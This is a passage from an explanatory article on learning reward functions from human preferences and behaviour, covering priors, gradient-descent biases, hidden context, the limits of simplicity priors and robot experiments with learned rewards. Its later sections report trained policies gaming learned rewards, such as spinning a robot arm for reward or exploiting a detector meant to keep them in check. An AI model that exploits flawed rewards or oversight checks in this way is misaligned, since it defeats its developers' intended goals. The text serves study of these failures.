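Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters. They drew true reward weights from a Gaussian distribution, then ran their method with either that Gaussian or a uniform distribution as the prior. In a 24-by-24 grid with 36 weights, the learned weights were 0.83 away from the true ones with the Gaussian prior and 4.45 away with the uniform one. Yet the resulting policies lost about the same amount of value, 0.16 with the Gaussian prior and 0.13 with the uniform one, so most of the extra error seems to have been harmless in that environment. In a 32-by-32 grid with 1,024 weights, the uniform prior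 led to worse policies too, with a loss of 2.17 against 0.87. Developers who learn reward functions from people don't know the true prior, so they can't count on the advantage of matching it.

In the same paper, Choi and Kim recast five older algorithms as searches for the most probable reward function. Four use a uniform prior, including Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled behaviour. That algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, so much of the selection depends on which features the designer chooses.

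Another of the four is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It chooses the distribution over behaviour with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, among the many that match the expert's average features. This determines which behaviour to predict, but not which reward function to return when several predict the same behaviour. For example, if accuracy and length rose in a fixed ratio across all possible behaviour, maximum entropy would again determine only w_a + 10w_l.

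### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, can narrow the function class instead. It learns a reward function alongside a network trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. In its best-known form, the reward depends only on the current state. This restriction is meant to exclude potential shaping, so that the reward still works when the environment changes.

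The method has a recovery theorem, which says when the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and actions must have certain outcomes. The expert's choices must follow the maximum-entropy model, and the learner must fit them exactly. Under these conditions, two reward functions g₁ and g₂ that fit can differ only by shaping, so for every possible move from a state s to a state s′,

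g₂(s) − g₁(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so the potential Φ must be equal in all the states that the system can reach from s in one step. The theorem also requires that these sets of next states, for different s, overlap in a chain that connects all the states. Φ is therefore the same everywhere, and g₂ − g₁ is a constant.

This last condition fails for a robot that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so Φ can be 1 on black squares and 0 on white. With a discount of 0.9, the learner could then subtract 1 from the reward of every black square and add 0.9 to every white one without changing the best route. But if a new environment lets the robot stand still, it can collect the extra 0.9 at every step by waiting on a white square.

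State-only rewards also can't represent a preference about how the system acts, such as a dislike of sudden braking, unless the state records those actions. If people have such a preference, the learner will still return a state-only reward, but it won't be the true one.

### Biases from the training procedure

A learner with no penalty still has a bias, because its final weights depend on where they start and how training changes them. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the accuracy-and-length example, a small change in w_l affects the reward difference ten times as much as the same change in w_a, so each step changes w_l ten times as much as w_a. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.02, 0.20), the same weights that the weak L2 penalty gave.

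Weights that start at (1, 0) end near (1.01, 0.10) and predict 50% for the correct short answer. Weights that start at (2, 0) don't move, because they already fit the preferences. The starting point works like the centre of a Gaussian prior.

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In this example it would change both weights equally and end at about (0.18, 0.18), with a prediction of 16%. This is slightly better than 12%, but for reasons unrelated to what judges value.

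Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, can select the wrong reward function even when only the right one fits the data. Suppose 1% of the training pairs compare a correct short answer with a wrong long one, and judges prefer the correct answer in 88% of these too. Only weights of (2, 0) now fit all the data. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent gets close to (0.02, 0.19) within a few dozen steps, because the other 99% of the pairs push the weights that way. It then takes more than 8,000 steps to rank the correct short answer first. If length were measured in tens of words, it would rank that answer first from the first step.

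*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) describes training for a single pass through the data as an extreme form of early stopping. The example suggests that reward models, which are commonly trained this way, could also fail to learn from rare but informative comparisons.

Training behaves differently when a reward function can rank every pair as the judges did, so that the data are separable. Larger weights then always lower the loss, and no finite weights minimise it. For models that are weighted sums of features, Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but their direction settles. It approaches the direction of the weights that solve

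minimise w_a² + w_l², subject to r(chosen) − r(rejected) ≥ 1 for every pair

This is the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest reward difference in the data as large as possible for a given size of the weights. Pairs with large reward differences soon have almost no effect on the loss, so the pairs with the smallest differences determine the direction of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with linear regression, where gradient descent selects the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. Explicit L1 and L2 penalties also select a maximum-margin solution as they become vanishingly weak, with the size of the weights measured by the L1 or L2 norm respectively.

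If all ten thousand pairs differ by 1 in accuracy and 10 in length, and judges always choose the more accurate answer, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 10), which again mostly rewards length. In the limit, adding just one pair in which a correct short answer beats a wrong long one changes the direction to (1, 0), which rewards only accuracy.

Gradient descent approaches that limit slowly. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.01, it would need roughly 2.5 million steps just to rank the extra pair correctly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The loss can therefore be tiny long before the direction settles.

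Held-out loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, so each one adds more to the loss. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 passes through the data to 8.9% after 4,000, while its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They recommend watching the error rate instead.

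*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the margin result to explain why trained models generalise, since standard theorems show that a large margin limits errors on new examples. Those theorems assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training data, so a large margin on pairs whose better answer is always longer gives no guarantee for pairs whose better answer is shorter.

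The proofs also cover only simple models and some special cases of deeper networks. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum or randomness to gradient descent didn't change the direction it converged to in their tests, but Adam converged to a different one. Researchers still mostly need experiments to find out which reward functions the full training of a large neural network favours.

### When no reward function fits

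In the cases so far, at least one reward function matched the judges' choices. Often none does, because judges apply different criteria and the data don't record which criteria each judge used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context".

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and the information has a value of −1 for each of them, because it is an inconvenience, and 20 for each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, and the Bradley-Terry fit treats this disagreement between two groups as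 a moderate preference that everyone shares. It therefore gives answers with the information a reward about 1.4 lower than answers without it.

With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average probability of beating the others. Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely to appear, that data are unlimited and that the learner can give each answer any reward. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Ignoring the weak penalty, every answer a satisfies

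average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

where σ is the logistic function. The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The Borda count ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. The two can differ when a minority has much more at stake, and even when the majority prefers the more valuable answer in every pair. No method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to strong preferences isn't always bad, since favouring the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. But the Borda count gives judges, like voters, a reason to misreport their preferences.

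One study used HH-RLHF to test the effect of mixed criteria. In this public data set, half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. The study trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Predicts which answer people find more helpful |
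|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model has no information about which criterion applies, so its rewards are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. According to one version, hidden context accounted for about half of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data and 23% on the harmlessness data.

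When no reward function fits the preferences exactly, the best fit also depends on which answers the developer sampled, because it matches each answer's average win rate against those answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove this dependence in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce.

Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Even if these rankings stay fixed, the rewards depend on how often the developer samples each answer. If the developer samples all three equally often, they receive equal rewards. If B makes up half the sample and A and C a quarter each, A wins 54% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 46%, so A receives the highest reward. Sampling C more often would put B first instead.

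How often each pair is compared can affect which reward is fitted, even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and most judges choose correctly in every pair. But the judges find some differences hard to notice. They might prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first. More comparisons in the same proportions won't correct this, but comparing A with B more often can. When all the preferences are weak but in the same ratios, A moves ahead once comparisons of A with B make up more than half of the data.

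Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. In 15,001 votes covering 32 models, about 4.2% of the variation in preferences was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Random voting noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. A single score is apparently a good approximation for ranking models. These results average over many prompts and people, so they don't show how well a single score works for individual answers with flaws that judges struggle to notice.

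## Is a preference for simple explanations enough to find what a person wants?

The methods described so far assume a fixed link between what people want and what they choose, such as the Bradley-Terry formula or Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that experts take better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. A learner that doesn't know which mistakes a person makes has to infer them along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to get both right.

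### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, which here means everything the person would do in every situation. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if

p(R) = π

The learner knows π and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help it.

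Without some assumption about how a person's planner turns a reward function into a policy, we can't infer anything from their behaviour about what they want. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy π explains their behaviour equally well with any reward function.

A system that acts on a guess could do badly. The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Using a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose a system must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from taking an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Whichever option the system picks, its regret could be 2, and if it tosses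 a coin, its expected regret could still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use "high regret" to mean a loss that the system can't rule out, not necessarily one it should expect.

### Six explanations of the same bids

The competing explanations can be plausible. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a person bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The announcer first mentions a high or a low number, then offers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour".

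Suppose the person bids £7 for milk and £5 for dark after a high number, and £5 for milk and £3 for dark after a low one. The obvious explanation is that the person values milk at £6 and dark at £4, and that an anchoring bias moves each bid £1 towards the number just mentioned. But the person might have the same anchoring bias and value dark at £6 and milk at £4, while the pleasant sound of "sweet" adds £2 to each milk bid and the unpleasant sound of "sour" takes £2 off each dark bid. The influence of the numbers or of the words could also be something the person enjoys rather than a mistake.

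| Biases | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Milk chocolate |
| None | Milk chocolate, and naming prices close to numbers just heard |
| Anchoring and the sound of the words | Dark chocolate |
| The sound of the words | Dark chocolate, and naming prices close to numbers just heard |
| Anchoring | Dark chocolate, and chocolate that people call sweet |
| None | Dark chocolate, chocolate that people call sweet, and naming prices close to numbers just heard |

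All six pairs predict the same bids, but an assistant buying unlabelled chocolate for this person should choose milk in the first two cases and dark in the other four.

An experiment wouldn't settle whether the person has an anchoring bias or enjoys matching numbers because, Armstrong argues, a learner can explain any result by adding another desire. If people could choose the number that the announcer mentions, someone with an anchoring bias might pick a random number or their own valuation, while someone who enjoys matching numbers might pick a low one and pay less. But the learner could explain picking one's own valuation as a wish to name it when asked. That looks contrived to us because we already assume, for example, that people want money and have no particular wish to name certain numbers. The learner would need the same assumptions, and it can't get them from the bids.

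### Why program length doesn't favour the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann define "simplest" using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a chosen programming language. A learner can turn this into a prior by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

They then construct three degenerate pairs, which explain the behaviour without saying anything useful about what the person wants.

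| Planner | Reward function | What a system maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person does |

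These pairs are almost as short as any explanation can be. Whatever the shortest pair is, a program can run its planner on its reward function to produce π. A few more lines then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair) + c

where c is a small constant, however complicated the person is.

Any pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the planner −p reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Program length therefore barely distinguishes a person who competently pursues what they want from one who is systematically bad at pursuing the opposite.

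The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these constructions briefly. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but they would need to know the true pair to do so.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the rational and anti-rational pairs. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a learner could still combine two degenerate pairs, using each in different situations. Penalties on the size of the reward weights, such as L1 and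 L2, are smallest when the reward is zero, so they would favour the indifferent pair if the learner could choose the planner freely.

Rohin Shah, introducing a republished version of Armstrong's original argument, wrote that its machine-learning equivalent would be that regularisation doesn't work. He found the proof suggestive, but said it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation.

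### Could the true pair still be the shortest?

So far, the argument shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. To conclude that a simplicity prior prefers them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be noticeably longer. They state this as a conjecture and give three reasons for it:

- The true pair has to specify a great many biases in detail, such as why anchoring seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine.
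- People disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so choosing one pair takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.
- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, without success.

A serious objection to this step is that the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may work by storing what the person wants and then planning, imperfectly, how to get it. The true pair would then be the shortest, because the degenerate pairs would have to contain it to produce π and then add a few lines.

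None of the three reasons excludes this possibility. The true pair is surely complicated, but so is the behaviour, and only the difference in complexity matters. A pair can also contain more information than the behaviour without needing a longer program. For example, we can work out what would have happened in other circumstances from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but not from a list of actual events. Yet the laws and initial state may still be the shortest way to generate that list. And failing to find a short program for the pair is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

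Another part of the objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. One can "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing, and this explanation, too, need be only slightly longer than the shortest one.

One reply is that physicists mainly want to predict events. The equivalent here is predicting behaviour, and simplicity may work well for that, but even perfect prediction would not separate what a person wants from their mistakes. Another reply, from Armstrong and Mindermann, is that the true pair determines how far the person falls short in each situation, whereas the degenerate pairs give trivial answers, such as no shortfall anywhere. The true pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the behaviour and this record of mistakes. But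 if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the person's wants, adding the record of mistakes makes it barely longer, so this second reply is circular.

Small differences in length can change the odds a lot. If the true pair is the shortest and a degenerate pair is 50 bits longer, the prior favours the true pair by about a quadrillion to one. If the true pair is 50 bits longer instead, the odds are reversed. The mirror image of the true pair might differ from it by only ten bits or so, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and those odds might reverse in a language where finding a minimum takes less code than finding a maximum.

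If we accept a reasonable language, it is hard to dispute that the short pairs are nearly equal in length. Neither the conjecture about the true pair nor the claim that Occam's razor suffices has been proved. The answer seems to depend on whether human behaviour comes from something like a stored reward function. If it comes from many habits, drives and rules, the shortest program for it may contain no such function, and someone would have to decide which parts count as wants and which as mistakes. Relying on program length to make that decision would be risky.

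Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to learn what people want. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about likely preferences and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner would need some of these assumptions too.

### When the data are comparisons

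With preference data, the planner becomes a model of how judges choose. If h is such a model, the probability of the data under a reward function r is

P(data | r) = sum over h of P(data | r, h) × P(h)

To calculate this, the learner needs P(h), its prior over kinds of judge. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula put all of that prior on one kind of judge, who makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose the better answer.

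This assumption excludes the indifferent and anti-rational judges. If judges favoured the worse answer, choosing A over B with probability σ(−(r(A) − r(B))), then reversing the sign of r would restore the ordinary formula. Both accounts would fit the comparisons equally well, so only the developer's assumption about judges rules out the reversed reward.

A Bradley-Terry fit treats anything judges do systematically as something they want. In the earlier example, comparing short correct answers with long wrong ones was supposed to show whether judges valued accuracy or length. Suppose they mostly choose the long wrong answers. They may value length, or they may value accuracy and take length as a sign of it. The fit will return a reward for length in both cases. More comparisons of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but giving judges time to check the facts might, if we assume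 that people make fewer mistakes when they check.

The argument that every reward function fits carries over fully to judges. The argument about program length probably does too, since the same constructions work for them. In practice, developers don't search over all possible judges, so they won't get a reward of zero. They are more likely to fit something like the rational pair in the table, with a reward that includes the judges' mistakes.

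Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a person comparing outcomes can see them and partly tell whether they meet the goal. A person's own actions show only what the person expected to work. Separating goals from beliefs may therefore take weaker assumptions with comparisons than with observed behaviour.

### Mistaking means for ends

Marklund and Van Roy study one systematic feature of judges in detail. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they often consider where each clip is heading. A chess player prefers a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because it makes winning more likely. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what comes after. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

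rewards within the clip + V(final state)

where V is the reward that the judge expects from then on, whether or not the judge is right.

A learner with the usual model can then rank two actions in the wrong order. Suppose action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 0.5, but the clip of action 1 happens to end in a state with V = 1 and the clip of action 2 ends in a state with V = −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so the judge chooses action 1 about 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the learner assigns action 1 the higher reward.

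Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The system begins in a starting state worth 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the system enters a preparatory state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal worth M. After the goal, it returns to the start.

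With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle lasts about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the system can do. Suppose the learner assigns the correct rewards to the start and the goal but gives the preparatory state a reward of 5, because people like to see the system get there. Under the learned reward, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns 1.03. The system therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

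Comparisons can produce a much larger error than this. If both clips are one step long and start in the same state, the current reward cancels, and the judge's choice depends only on where each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that when such comparisons link all the states, a learner with unlimited data returns V plus a constant. In the example, the learned rewards would be about 0 for the start, 97 for the preparatory state and 99 for the goal. Staying in the preparatory state then looks best whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that severe misalignment still follows.

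Potential shaping can reward progress harmlessly because it takes back a state's bonus when the system leaves that state. Here, the system instead receives the bonus for every step it spends in the state.

The theorems about misalignment apply only to this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the system can't reach the goal often but can linger in a state that leads to it. They say their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real cases. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives a practical case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons stopped at the top of the ladder.

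A better model of the judge can avoid the problem. Marklund and Van Roy fit r and V together and use only r as the goal. This table shows when a learner recovers a reward function that matches the judge's goals, given unlimited data and, where needed, correct knowledge of the environment. In the table, "regret" refers to the model that Knox and colleagues proposed.

| How the judge scores a clip | Learner assumes rewards within the clip | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
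|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards within the clip | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with incorrect beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does well partly because it includes the usual model as the special case where V is zero. It also tolerates a judge's false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both.

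The extra flexibility requires more data. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when the judges gave more weight to the future. Comparing clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because V then cancels. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner can identify V but not r from single-step clips with a shared starting point, whichever model it uses.

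### When a known prior is enough

A learner needs some model of the judge, so it helps to know which errors in that model are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies these errors for the case where rewards are inferred from unlimited data on behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir give a formula for how often a person takes each action. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using this formula finds a reward function with the correct optimal policies even if the person's actual frequencies differ from the formula's, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This guarantee doesn't hold for a learner that assumes people always act optimally.

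This result holds for many kinds of random error, but not for a person who usually makes the wrong choice. It also doesn't hold if the discount or the account of how the environment responds to actions is wrong. With either error, none of the standard models guarantees exactly the same optimal policies, though Skalse and Abate expect the policies to be similar if the error is small.

Prior knowledge about the reward function can help. Skalse and Abate consider a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. The learner succeeds with at least that probability if two conditions hold. First, it returns a member of the set whenever one fits the data. Second, the assumed model of the person is good enough that every reward function in the set that fits the data is equivalent to the true one.

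A prior must therefore exclude the wrong reward functions that fit the preferences, as well as include the true one. Suppose we are 95% sure that the judges of the original ten thousand pairs, where accuracy and length rise together, care only about accuracy and choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A learner restricted to accuracy-based rewards will then be right with probability at least 95%. This guarantee no longer holds if the learner can also choose rewards for length.

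The restriction can also make other errors harmless. If we know that only one transition has any reward, for instance, a wrong discount doesn't matter because the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate mention sparse reward functions (those that are zero almost everywhere) as another possible set, but leave more specific results to future work. Their condition doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone still has to supply the set of reward functions and a suitable model of the person.

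### When small errors in the model stay small

No model of human judgement will be perfect, and even a nearly correct model can fail to give a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any data set of continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, but whose true reward parameters are very far from the learned ones.

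The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, under certain reward parameters, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around the single observed action. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

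They then prove a positive result under an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. In that case,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ̃ and θ* are the learned and true reward parameters, c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the KL divergence is between the person's behaviour and the model. Halving the model's error halves this limit. The assumption seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

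Hong and colleagues simulated people with specific biases, such as short-sightedness or too much confidence in their control over events. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the learned reward. The researchers also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to get models of increasing accuracy. The error in the learned reward fell as the model came closer to the human policy.

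This is encouraging, but the test was easy in some respects. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The models improved by moving directly towards the players' actual behaviour, and a researcher with a mistaken theory of human error might not be able to improve a model that way. The players gave demonstrations rather than comparisons. The theory also assumes that the data identify a unique reward, which rules out cases like accuracy and length.

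A small error in the reward can also cause a large error in behaviour. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters because some environments magnify slight disagreements between reward functions. In the version of the three-state example with a goal worth 100, the learned reward was wrong in only one state, by 6 points, but it led the system to choose the worst available policy.

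## What do reward models learn when a surface feature also predicts the preferences?

We can work out the two-weight example by hand, but for a large neural network, researchers have to train reward models and examine the results. Some of the most informative experiments compute the preferences from a known reward function. Any difference between the learned reward and the known one must then come from the learner or the choice of examples, not from the judges.

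These experiments look for spurious features, which are properties that predict the preferences in the training data but aren't what the judges value.

### Simulated robots with a known reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward function. To get a mix of good and bad behaviour, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They then compared every pair among 324 runs, 52,326 pairs in total, and marked the run with the higher true return in each pair as preferred.

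The reward model was a small neural network whose inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. Its training already used early stopping and weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Test pairs that the reward model ranked correctly | Success rate of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate of a policy trained on the true reward |
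|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed even though they did well on the learned reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the unsuccessful policy higher than the successful one. In feeding, for example, the unsuccessful policy scored 277 and the successful one 124.

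In the feeding task, the reward model learned to use signed distance instead of absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's, in centimetres from front to back, so that d is negative while the spoon is in front of the face. In simplified form, the true reward for distance is −|d| and the learned one is d. Both are −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and rise to 0 as it arrives. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 but the learned reward is 10. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the two rewards seldom differed. The trained robot moved its spoon towards the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the person's head.

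The new policy folded up the reaching arm and spun it. In the training data, high-speed states had slightly higher reward on average, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its ranking of the recorded runs. But the policy could spin the arm much faster than the arm had moved in those runs, and a small weight multiplied by a very high speed produced a large reward.

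The data contained some evidence against these learned rewards. The labels came directly from the true reward function, so that function would have ranked every test pair correctly, while the learned ones got between 2% and 7% wrong. This resembles the earlier example in which 1% of the pairs ruled out a reward for length, but gradient descent took thousands of steps to respond to them.

More data helped in some tasks. In feeding, the success rate rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Reaching improved only from 4% to 10%, and scratching from 0% to 1%. Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated running animal, whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 pairs, the learned reward scored a poor policy above a good one, but with 52,326 pairs it ranked them correctly. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, since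 the reward model receives the forward speed directly.

### Changing what the reward model can see

Some inputs, including the arm's joint angles and speeds in the reaching task, had no effect on the true reward. Removing all of these distractors made the policy much better, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. This is the same remedy as removing length from the inputs in the two-weight example.

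It didn't work for feeding. The main error there was that the reward model had learned the wrong function of an input it needs, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

When information about what happened to the food was removed from the feeding reward model's input, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. So the robot failed because the reward model couldn't learn the task without this input, even though a policy could perform it.

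The scratching task shows that having the right inputs may not be enough. To earn the main reward, the robot has to touch the target, move a minimum distance from its previous point of contact and keep its force below a limit. The reward model received all the measurements it needed to check these conditions. But the policy failed even after the researchers tried more data, larger networks and removing distractors. It improved greatly once they added an input called "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement.

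Tien and colleagues suspect that training settles on a few variables that predict the reward throughout a run, and so fails to find a rule that combines many variables, each relevant only at certain moments. The larger networks could probably have represented the correct rule without the extra input. If so, the extra input helped by making the rule easier to find, and knowing the function class isn't enough to predict which reward a network will learn.

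### When a closer fit gives a worse reward

The researchers also simulated imperfect judges. One judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula and, in one set of experiments, mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Reward models trained on its choices were at least as accurate on test pairs as those trained on perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. Distractors increased the damage, as did adding more data with the same proportion of errors.

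In the feeding task, larger networks steadily improved the policy when the reward model was trained on the full data set. With only 780 pairs, they tended to make policies worse.

To see what was going wrong, Tien and colleagues measured EPIC, the distance between reward functions described earlier, on two samples. One came from the reward model's training data and the other from the states that policies visited while training on a learned reward. Distances in this table are comparable only within each pair of rows.

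| Reward model | Distance from the true reward on the reward model's training data | Distance on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels from the noisy judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food not visible | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the noisy labels both produced a reward function closer to the true one on the training data but further from it on the states the policy visited. Some of these differences are small, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, but their direction was the same in both comparisons. The missing food data was easier to detect because it produced a reward function far from the true one on both samples.

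Two attempted fixes failed. The researchers penalised the policy for visiting states unlike the training data, using a separate network to recognise such states, but the policy learned to exploit that network's errors as well. In a preliminary test, they also collected new comparisons from the latest policy and updated the reward model for 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

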